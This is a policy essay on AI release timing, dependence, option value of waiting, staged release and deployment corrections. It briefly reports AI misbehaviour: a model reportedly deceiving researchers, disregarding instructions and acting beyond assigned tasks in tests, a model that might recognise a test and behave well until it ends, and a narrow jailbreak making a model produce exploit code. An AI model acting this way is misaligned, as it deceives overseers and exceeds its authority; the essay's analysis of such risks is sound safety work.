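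More than 80% of network administrators use AI, compared with under 8% of receptionists, so a single range for all office work is of little use to any particular employer.

In medicine, systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely, according to Bengio and colleagues. These years lengthen the correction window only if the trials and approvals catch the system's faults, which Epic's own tests of its sepsis tool failed to do. A fault that appears only in real use stays hidden during the delay, so the delay postpones its discovery as much as it postpones hospitals' dependence on the system.

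The range for dependence in medicine is therefore measured from when a hospital begins using a system, and reflects how long experienced staff might take to lose the skills to work without it. A fault such as a missed cancer could take years to notice, because the patient may not have symptoms until much later. Hospitals could easily have plenty of time to correct an obvious fault, but already depend on the system by the time anyone notices a subtle one.

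The defence estimate is based mainly on the Pentagon, which had used Claude in Maven for about two years before the order to remove it. The removal period is seven months, and noticing a fault could add between a few weeks and more than a year, because secrecy prevents most outsiders from checking the results. When a model suggests targets, the right answer may also never be known. The window could be wider for an office tool on an unclassified network.

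People can become attached to a chatbot much faster than an organisation can rearrange its staff. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before. Fifteen months after GPT-4o's release, some users were attached enough to force its return. Crude flattery is quick to detect, but if a companion chatbot slowly made somebody more isolated, the effect could go unnoticed for years. Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research on sustained relationships with chatbots, and outside researchers have limited access to the conversations.

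Standard tests may not do much to reveal faults in companion chatbots. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice or supporting conspiracy theories. The warm models scored about as well on standard tests as the originals. The warmth that makes people attached to a chatbot may therefore come with faults that appear only in use, after users have begun to get attached.

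All five ranges are based on past delays, and experts dispute whether these are a guide to future ones. If organisations start to adopt AI much faster, the upper ends of the ranges for office work and medicine will be too high.

### Whether dependence has a threshold

Withdrawing a system usually becomes harder gradually, so there may be no point at which dependence suddenly becomes too high. The estimate also depends heavily on the limit chosen. For the insurer, lowering the limit from 40% to 20% leaves a window of about three weeks, while raising it to 60% leaves 2.8 years.

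Some losses happen at a threshold. A hospital crosses one when it loses the last person on its night shift who can read a scan unaided. The evidence for a threshold across society as a whole is much weaker. Bengio and colleagues discuss whether many small losses of human autonomy could add up and cross one, but they call this highly speculative and note that nobody has a method for measuring it.

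A limit can be useful even when the harm has no threshold, just as speed limits help although the risk from driving rises smoothly with speed. But an organisation shouldn't rely on one number. It could calculate the window for several limits, or estimate how much harm withdrawal would do next year and the year after and see how fast that rises. Regular tests of how well staff work without AI, which Bengio and colleagues mention as a way to detect over-reliance, would be a better basis for these estimates than intensity.

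### Whether each new model restarts the clock

The estimate of the time left to correct a fault depends on whether we count from each update or from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so if we count from each update, the time never runs out, because no version is in use long enough for anyone to depend on it. If we count from 2022 instead, much of the time had passed before the latest fault existed.

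Both can be right, depending on the fault. If only one version has the fault, the developer can restore the previous version, which OpenAI could do in about a day. This works only until the developer retires the old version or customers' software stops working with it. If every language model has the fault, restoring an earlier version doesn't help, and what matters is how heavily people rely on the capability.

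Suppose the insurer's new model had arrived when AI already did 30% of the claims work. At a speed of 0.8, the department would reach its 40% limit in 0.64 years. If the insurer can restore the old model within a week of the release, it has more than seven months to spare. If the fault takes a year to notice and fix, the window is about −0.4 years, even though the model is new. A developer that releases an upgrade to established users may therefore have less time to correct a fault than it had with the first version.

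Frequent updates also make faults harder to notice. If a model is updated as often as GPT-4o was, a new version arrives about every ten weeks, slightly less than the 81 days between the false tip and Anthropic's call to the police. By the time somebody has established a fault, most users may have moved to another version, and researchers have to find out whether the new one has the same fault. A study that takes two years will nearly always describe a model that hardly anyone still uses. This is a weakness of the formula, which assumes the fault stays the same while people look for it.

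### Who decides what is acceptable

Data alone can't determine how much disruption is acceptable. The US government gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude and most other agencies no time, because it judged that the country could bear the disruption to those agencies but not to the Pentagon. A government at peace might have given the Pentagon less time.

How much disruption is acceptable also depends on the fault. A hospital should tolerate months of delays to remove a system that misses tumours, but probably not to remove one that writes clumsy letters. A single system in one hospital can therefore have several correction windows, one for each kind of fault. Keeping a faulty system also often harms different people than removing it would. An insurer may consider it unacceptable to withdraw its claims system, while customers whose valid claims the system rejects would gladly wait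 a few weeks for a person to review them.

This objection is right, and it applies to every range in the table, because each includes a judgement about what users would tolerate. The formula at least separates that judgement from the facts. Two people who disagree about the limit can still agree on the speed of adoption and the time needed for repairs, and can see how much their disagreement matters. If the insurer would need three years to notice and fix a problem, the window is negative at limits of 20% and 40%, and less than a year even at 60%.

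Political choices can also change later. As people come to rely on a system, they have more reason to argue that its faults are tolerable or that heavier dependence is acceptable. Raising either limit increases the time for correction that the formula gives, even though nobody finds or fixes faults any faster.

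## The value of waiting when a release cannot be undone

Some releases leave no correction window. Nobody can recall open weights, and customers may depend on a hosted system before anyone notices its fault. A developer that fears such a fault can release the system anyway or wait and learn more. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much waiting is worth when a step is irreversible and more information will arrive later. They call the added value of waiting "option value" because it comes from keeping a choice open.

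### Wild land and a Paris ring road

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how valuable it will be in its natural state. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its average and compares the totals. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

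Averages leave out the fact that a planner who waits can decide later, knowing more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out for two periods. Let K be the future value of keeping the land wild and D the future value of developing it. Then:

option value = E[max(K, D)] − max(E[K], E[D])

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result for a planner who learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second term is the average result for a planner who picks the use that looks better on average today. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows the facts can always do at least as well.

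By waiting, the planner still gives up whatever the project would have earned in the meantime. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, therefore concludes that a firm should invest only when delay would cost more than the expected information is worth.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new AI model brings $10 million in benefits in each of two periods, but has a 10% chance of a fault that does $100 million of harm per period. Everyone learns at the end of the first period whether it has the fault.

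In the first period, the expected harm is 10% of 100, which cancels the benefit of 10, so the value of a release depends on the second period. If the developer can withdraw the model freely, it keeps a sound model and withdraws a faulty one. This gives it a 90% chance of earning 10, so the release is worth 9. If it can't withdraw the model, the second period is the same gamble as the first, and the release is worth 0.

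Now suppose the developer waits one period and testing reveals any fault. It earns nothing in the first period and releases only a sound model in the second, so waiting is worth 9. A planner using averages would have valued waiting at 0, the same as irreversible release, and so would have missed the option value of 9.

Most hosted models can be withdrawn, but at some loss to the developer. If the developer loses c by withdrawing a faulty model, and has to do so one time in ten, release is worth 9 − 0.1c. This value falls to 0 when c is 90. If c is higher than 90, the developer would rather keep the faulty model for another period, at a net loss of 90, than withdraw it. Since c grows as people come to depend on the model, the value of a release depends on how early somebody notices the fault. Release is worth 8 if c is 10 by then, but only 3 if c has grown to 60.

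If the fault can be found only through use, the developer learns nothing by waiting and faces the same gamble one period later, so the value of waiting is 0.

Real tests miss some faults. If testing reveals the fault with probability s, waiting is worth 9s. Waiting is then better than releasing the model to everyone if c, the cost of withdrawal, is more than 90(1 − s), assuming that a full release would reveal any fault. If tests catch half of all faults, waiting is better only if withdrawal would cost more than 45.

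In the example, the developer gives up nothing on average by waiting, because the first period is worth nothing on average. If the benefit is 12 instead of 10, the first period is worth 2. Irreversible release is then worth 4, waiting with learning is worth 10.8, and waiting without learning is worth 2. Learning therefore adds 8.8 to the value of waiting, but waiting is only 6.8 better than release, because the developer gives up the first period's 2. Fisher treated these two measures as equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that they differ, and the smaller one is the better guide to whether a developer should wait.

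### If time alone reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of turning out to be harmful, and the more capable it is, the more harm it would do. If the harm appears, half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. They suggest that secondary schools could get stuck this way if chatbots turned out to damage learning.

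In their model, people learn about the harm only by waiting. If it exists, it appears after 20 years on average, however many sectors use the technology, so every quiet year is mildly good news. After 20 quiet years, the chance of a hidden harm has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Society should let a sector adopt the technology once

current gain > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the chance that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing harm appears (5%), η is the chance of getting stuck (50%) and L is everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

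Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and speed up as confidence grows. The best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology raises yearly growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A better technology should spread more slowly because it would do more harm if it went wrong, and because a brief delay is a small loss compared with a very rich future. Slower adoption of a better technology is best only if the harm would exceed the technology's output. If the harm would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

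The direction of this result is more convincing than its timescale, which depends heavily on the assumed speed of learning. If the harm takes an average of two years to appear instead of 20, the same equations give full adoption in about 12 years. The figure of almost 60 years also depends on a growth rate of 3.8%, which is close to the model's 4% discount rate and so gives the future enormous weight.

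Firms in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this, but setting them requires a lot of information. A simpler policy would bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date.

### If only use reveals the harm

A common objection to waiting is that some faults appear only in use. Gans (2024) models this objection in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He replaces Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that time alone brings information. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology.

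A developer has reason to move faster if adoption is reversible. In the two-period example, a developer that could learn nothing from use should release the model only if the chance of a fault is below 10%. If use reveals the fault and the developer can withdraw the model without loss, it can accept a chance of up to about 18%.

If adoption is irreversible, the best initial release depends on whether people already expected AI to be worth adopting. Those who did should start with a smaller release than they otherwise would, so that fewer users are stuck with the AI if it turns out badly. Those who thought it too risky may have a reason to allow a little use to gain information. With the example's numbers, the best choice in Gans's model is an irreversible release to half of the users. This has an even chance of exposing a fault and is worth 2.25, while releasing to everyone and waiting are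 both worth 0.

The objection therefore shifts the answer away from waiting, but not necessarily to a full release. One formula covers all the versions of the example:

V = p × (9 − 0.1cx)

V is the value of the policy, p is the chance that a fault comes to light during the first period, and x is the share of users who have the model by then. The loss from withdrawing the model from everyone is c, which is at most 90. At that value, release is effectively irreversible.

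| Policy | p | x | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and tests catch every fault | 1 | 0 | Any | 9 |
| Wait, and tests catch half | 0.5 | 0 | Any | 4.5 |
| Wait, but only use reveals faults | 0 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Release to everyone, with cheap withdrawal | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Release to everyone, irreversibly | 1 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Release to a tenth of users, irreversibly | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 | 4.05 |

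The last row assumes that a tenth of the users have an even chance of exposing the fault. A limited release works well when a few users can reveal nearly as much as everyone would. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that they can, and cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example. It finds that a developer releases an uncertain system to more people than it should, because other people bear most of the harm. Taxing the harm doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't tell by how much. The paper recommends that the regulator require a trial when the risk is uncertain enough, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. In its model, a trial is worthless if nobody can reverse the release, so the argument supports trials of hosted models but not of open weights.

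The same reasoning applies to a company considering AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) points out that a company that simply waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how AI would fit its own work. A pilot project lets the company learn this without fully committing.

Small trials are least able to detect the harms caused by entrenchment itself. Gans notes that laboratory tests can measure direct effects but may miss how people adapt. For example, AI might discourage students at first by making schoolwork harder to assess, then help them later through personal tuition. Similarly, a trial in three hospitals can't show what happens once every hospital in a region has stopped training radiologists. For a fault like that, p may stay low until x is large, and by then c may be large too.

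A regulator often won't know whether time or use will reveal a harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) and *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) propose limiting how far firms can take a technology and adjusting the limit as the regulator learns more about the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* shows that such a limit works well whether the firm learns through time or through use, though it leaves open whether AI needs one yet.

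### Whom a delay holds back

Waiting can also give defenders a head start, for example to repair security holes before criminals have an AI model that finds them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for open weights. Nobody in its model learns about hidden faults during the delay, so the benefit is extra time for defenders rather than option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. The harm of being unable to recall the weights is a fixed amount that is added when they are published.

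Withholding a model's weights delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights, train its own model on the outputs of a hosted one, or use a comparable foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may be unable to do any of these. If well-equipped adversaries find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding gives the adversaries an advantage.

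The developer could give selected defenders the model early and publish it later. This helps only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute. If the developer never published the model, and each side had a constant chance of success every month, the probability of that would be

a/(a + d)

where a is the average time adversaries need to find a substitute and d is the average time defenders need to finish. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries need three months and defenders two years, so the probability is 3/27, or 11%. A year of exclusive access gives almost the same probability. As a shrinks towards zero, the head start becomes worthless and the best delay shrinks to nothing.

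Open models were recently four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If adversaries need six months on average and defenders need five, the defenders have a 55% chance of finishing first. They could improve their odds by working faster, but asking for a longer delay would not help much. Adversaries who steal the weights would need less than the six months assumed here.

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model hosted, giving defenders early access before publication, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. In the baseline case, early access for defenders narrowly beats publishing with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is best in 44%, early access in 31%, hosting in 18% and publishing with few restrictions in 7%.

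These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Hosting is best in 8% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32% when they are wide. Hosting does best if a public model would attract many low-skilled criminals, whom even removable safeguards can deter, and if capable adversaries are slow to find substitutes. The inputs are illustrative, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure before a release than for choosing a policy.

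### Delay has victims too

One objection to waiting is that people who would have benefited from the system lose out in the meantime. A larger assumed benefit does strengthen the case for releasing sooner. In the two-period example, however, the benefit has to rise from 10 to more than 18 a period before irreversible release is better than waiting for a perfect test. A smaller increase is enough if the test is less reliable.

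Some losses from delay are also irreversible. A patient who dies while a hospital waits for a better diagnostic tool cannot benefit when the tool arrives. In such cases, irreversibility counts both for and against waiting, and the decision depends on the size of the harms on each side.

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that AI far more capable than people could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that successful AI would extend this to 1,400. On these assumptions, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

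Bostrom's fuller model lets the developer wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense only when the speed of research is somewhere in between, or when the initial risk is extreme. Arrow and Fisher's argument likewise gives waiting option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime.

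The 97% figure depends on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* also counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom notes, citing his earlier work, that including future generations can justify very long delays if those delays reduce the risk of extinction. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Few releases offer benefits close to these, so people would lose much less from a few months' delay to a new office assistant or coding model.

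### Rivals may release anyway

The two-period example assumes that nothing happens while the developer waits, but a competitor may release the same capability in that time. Suppose that, with probability r, the competitor irreversibly releases an equally risky model in the first period. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − r) to society. That is less than before, but still no worse than an irreversible release by the developer itself, which is worth 0.

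Waiting is worse for society than releasing if the rival's model is more dangerous and the developer could have kept it off the market by releasing its own. If the rival's model has a 20% chance of the fault, it is worth −20 over the two periods. Waiting is then worth 9 − 29r, which is below 0 if r is more than 31%. A developer that uses this argument to justify a release therefore needs evidence that its rival is less careful and that releasing would keep the rival's model off the market.

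The developer also wants to protect its market share, so it may release even when everyone would be better off waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies competing through a period of rapid AI progress. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 75%. If they coordinate, it lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. If coordination can delay the result by at most a year, the probability is 47%. The model's assumptions were chosen to match a given amount of racing, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why competition can be a reason to seek an agreement as well as to hurry.

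Without an agreement, a developer can usefully wait only as long as a rival needs to catch up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) takes this to be about a year, based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and asks whether that is enough to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months, so the developer has at most 30. Safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, or about 17 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, this work would take more than 30 months, making the plan impossible.

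If safety research were somewhat more productive, a company that did it first and then developed the model at the usual pace could reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A year's delay could therefore reduce the risk greatly or hardly at all.

Some critics doubt that a race makes waiting pointless. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States and China are not in a true race over AI, and that such a race would not be worth running. If they are right, r is lower than developers tend to assume, and waiting is worth more.

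## Which safety work has to come before release

Delaying a release helps only if people use the time for work that would come too late afterwards. Developers can't do all their safety work in advance, and they can do some of it better once people are using the system. So they need a way to decide which work to finish before release.

The argument for doing safety work before release has four premises. Some faults show only after release. Meanwhile, people come to depend on the system. That dependence makes the faults harder to correct. For some faults, people depend on the system too heavily before anyone can notice and fix the problem.

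### The four premises

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why testing misses some faults. Testers can't try every use of a general-purpose model. Some failures appear only when the model meets other systems or determined criminals, and some harms take a long time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

A model can become more capable after its developer has tested it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can let a model compute for longer on each problem, connect it to other software, or give it data that the developer never had. In one case, a new way of using extra computing on each answer let a small open model match a larger reasoning model. The small model's developer could not have tested it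 with this technique, which had not yet been invented.

Better tests will catch more faults before release, and careless testing may explain many of the faults that people now find afterwards. OpenAI's testers had sensed something odd about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a test for flattery would probably have caught the problem. But even better tests can't catch harms that come from wide use itself, such as one subtle flaw appearing everywhere because most organisations have chosen the same model.

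The second premise, that dependence grows in the meantime, is weaker than it sounds. AI still does only a small share of American work, and most customers could switch to a rival. But some departments depend heavily on AI, and a developer releases a general-purpose model to everyone on the same day, usually without knowing who will rely on it.

O'Brien and colleagues support the third premise with two early withdrawals. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta removed Galactica, a scientific-writing model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers have built into their own products.

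However, a developer rarely has to withdraw a whole model. It can block one kind of request or restore the previous version, and neither gets much harder as the number of users grows. These measures work well for faults that affect only a few uses, but they don't help if a model makes subtle mistakes in everything it does and its older versions make them too.

The fourth premise is plainly true of open weights, which nobody can recall. For hosted models, its truth depends on estimates as uncertain as the sector windows given earlier, most of which range from below zero to several years. A developer could reasonably say that such figures don't justify keeping a useful product off the market. They are still reason enough to make preparations that take little effort, such as practising a rollback.

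The conclusion also needs a fifth premise, that work done before release can find the fault or limit its harm with reasonable effort. The first premise makes this harder to satisfy, because if a fault can show only in use, more testing before release won't find it and waiting has no option value. In that case, the useful work before release is preparing to notice and fix the fault once it appears.

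### Gradual release as a way to learn

Supporters of gradual deployment start from the same premise. They argue that if a fault can be found only through use, people should start using the system while few of them depend on it.

The history of Fable 5 gives them some support. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Researchers at Amazon did find a narrower one. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code to exploit one. The government acted on the researchers' report before customers had come to rely on the model.

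Gradual release has limits, though. Small trials miss harms that appear only at scale, and publishing a model's weights can't serve as a trial because nobody can reverse it. The early users also have to resemble the later ones. A small group of trusted companies is good at finding errors but poor at finding misuse, because it won't try most of the things that criminals will.

Within those limits, people who favour small, reversible releases and people who favour front-loading safety work disagree less than they seem to. Both want to find faults before many people depend on the system, and a small, reversible release is itself safety work done before general release.

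### Sorting the work

A developer usually knows whether it will publish the weights, whether users will see the model's mistakes, and which services might adopt it. These facts are enough to roughly separate the faults it must fix before release from those it can fix afterward, though only for faults that someone has thought of.

| Fault | Example | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
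| Spreads at once or can't be recalled | Hacking ability in open weights | Tests that can stop the release; removal of the ability | Protecting likely targets |
| Fast and visible, on a hosted service | Flattery in a chatbot | A practised rollback, monitoring, and a person with authority to act | Noticing the fault and restoring the old version |
| Slow and hard to see | Loss of skill | Measuring how people perform without AI | Repeating the measurement for years |
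| Stops an essential service | Failure of a system that controls a power grid | A trial and a tested fallback | Regular drills |

Developers can therefore leave some faults for users to find. Testing for months for an odd tone of voice would waste time if the company can restore the old model in a day. This doesn't apply to hosted models that act on the outside world. Anthropic could correct the model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, but the tip had already gone out. An agent that deletes files or attacks another company's computers does harm that a rollback won't undo, so its developer has to test for such behaviour before release.

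Slow harms need a baseline, which is a measurement taken before people start using the system. It has to be fairly large:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after, and n is the number of cases needed in each period. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose a hospital's doctors find growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies, as the Polish doctors did before they had AI. The hospital needs about 820 examinations without AI in each period to detect a fall of six percentage points, and about 3,400 to detect a fall of three. The true numbers are higher, because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

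Once every doctor uses AI for every examination, the hospital can no longer collect baseline data on examinations done without it. To separate the effect of AI from that of a heavier workload, the hospital also needs a comparison group, such as hospitals that adopt the system a year later. A developer can't do this work alone, but it could give hospitals a few months' notice so that they can do it, or a regulator could make a baseline a condition of approval.

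### Correcting a model in use

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of deployment correction, the measures a developer can take against a dangerous model that is already in use:

- restricting users, by banning some or admitting only an approved list;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- limiting what it can do, for example by filtering its answers;
- forbidding some uses, such as high-stakes ones;
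- shutting it down.

A developer can combine usage limits with exemptions for approved customers. In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour. This makes AI agents practical for the first time, and some people use them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. Because it drew up the list of approved customers in advance, it can act quickly without cutting off those services.

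In another scenario, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and attackers use that model to find ways past the filters on another company's hosted model. The hosted model becomes dangerous six months after release, although its developer has changed nothing. The developer shuts it down, and its most safety-critical customers fall back on weaker models or on people.

Most of the preparation in these scenarios happens before release. The developer decides what would trigger a correction and who can order one, arranges fallbacks for customers, and writes the possibility of a correction into contracts. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds continuous logging, since a company can't respond to behaviour it never recorded. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend that developers keep control of access to their models, though they accept that their measures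 are largely unenforceable for open models.

Fable 5 went through several of these corrections in two months. Anthropic shut it down on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier. This is a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. Poireault reports that, according to Anthropic, the classifier stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Before the general return, the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, an arrangement much like the approved list in the first scenario.

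In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. At launch, Anthropic had said that it set its safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

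If people will come to depend on a system, it is better to start with strict rules and loosen them later. When the rules start loose, customers build products on abilities that the developer may later have to remove, and each removal breaks some of those products. Loosening strict rules mostly gives customers more. However, strict rules at release force legitimate users, including many biologists, to wait or use another model.

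### Three release decisions

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

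It would have been a mistake for OpenAI to release the model with this fault and rely on a rollback to GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. People check an independent agent less often, so they would have been slow to notice that it was deceiving them, and in the meantime it could have done things that nobody could reverse. The delay also had little effect on users, since they kept GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later.

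The case is good evidence that tests before release can find serious misbehaviour and that a company will sometimes act on the results. It can't show how often such tests miss something. OpenAI also chose its own standard, and a company under more commercial pressure could choose a lower one.

Anthropic's decision on its November models was about who should have access. It offered one model at two levels of access, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which gives defenders the stronger tool while Anthropic can still withdraw it from anyone.

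The two levels only control misuse. If the underlying model tended to deceive people or had a blind spot in its reasoning, both versions would probably share the fault, so Anthropic has to test for such faults before releasing either. The arrangement also depends on keeping the weights secret, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filters.

Moonshot had fewer options because it intended to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's October report on the launch. Filtering the training data is the right kind of work for an open model because it changes what the model can do. Users would have to teach the model any skill it lacks, whereas they can easily get round a refusal.

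The result was modest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still far better at hacking than the previous model, which had scored 33%. The higher failure rate might frustrate a beginner but would hardly stop a patient attacker who can try again. Someone with the right material and enough computing power could also train some of the missing knowledge back in.

Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Those 12 days were its only chance to learn from public use while it could still withhold the weights. The flattery in GPT-4o came to light within 12 days, but the false tip to the police and the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests took much longer to discover. Hosting an open model for three to six months before publishing its weights would be an easy improvement, although the developer would lose some of its lead over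 other open models.

### How long testing lasts

Leading developers now seem to test each new model for weeks. They don't appear to publish a standard figure, so the length has to be inferred from individual releases. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If they spent 4,000 hours over four weeks, that would equal 25 people testing full-time. Selected organisations had also used an earlier Mythos model for about two months.

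Frequent releases leave little time for more safety work before each one. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, followed it with two smaller models later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable in five months. These intervals make six months of testing for each version unlikely, though they don't measure testing time directly, because a company can test one model while it trains the next.

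A few weeks of testing can be enough to find faults when adding testers or computers speeds up the search. Twenty-five people can try as many jailbreaks in a month as one person could in two years. But no number of testers can find out in a month whether doctors lose a skill over three years. Longer testing would be most valuable for open weights and for agents that act on their own, and would add little for harms that take years to appear.

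### Making the window longer

Customers and regulators can also give themselves more time after release. The insurer in the earlier example had 1.4 years to spare, assuming that noticing and fixing a fault took a year. If replacing the supplier took eight months of that year, and a tested exit plan cut this to one month, the insurer would have about two years to spare.

An exit plan specifies the replacement, keeps the customer's data in a form the replacement can use, and includes a rehearsal of the switch. Switching is much faster with a second supplier that already has security approval, which the Pentagon's alternatives to Claude lacked for classified work.

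In the earlier example, an insurer lost $3.4 million when its claims system was withdrawn overnight. With a second system already installed for $400,000, it might be down for two days and lose $100,000. If there is a 5% chance each year of a sudden withdrawal, the average cost over ten years is $1.7 million without the second system and $450,000 with it. The insurer could therefore spend up to $125,000 a year keeping the second system ready before it cost more, on average, than going without. Sudden withdrawal is a realistic risk. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that their flagship products "can be suspended with little warning", and their customers face the same risk.

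Keeping up staff skills raises the amount of AI use that an organisation can safely accept. If regular practice without AI let the insurer's claims department tolerate a 60% AI share instead of 40%, its window would double to 2.8 years. A second supplier doesn't replace this practice, because it doesn't help if every model has the same fault.

Limits on early use are best suited to critical services. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare AI with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and are still struggling with the security problems. An AI failure at a bank might cause a needless fraud alert, they write, but one at a utility could cut off power or water. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. They want safeguards built in now, before changing course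 becomes too expensive, and think the current investment boom can cover the cost.

A regulator could, for example, let AI advise a grid's operators for two years before it controls anything, or cap the share of a network that any one model can run. A low enough cap would keep the operators from reaching the point where losing the AI would be unacceptable. But the cap could stay in force after it is no longer needed. Where an AI system is safer than the people it would replace, people die each year it is delayed who would otherwise have lived, so the regulator should set a review date and state what evidence would end the rule.

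### Adaptation buffers and resilience

All these measures protect organisations that use AI. People can also be harmed by someone else's use of AI, which they cannot stop by cancelling a contract. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has proposed a plan to deal with this problem.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner points out that a government can keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the best model, but any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. A government that wants to keep everyone from gaining the ability to attack a power grid with AI therefore has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

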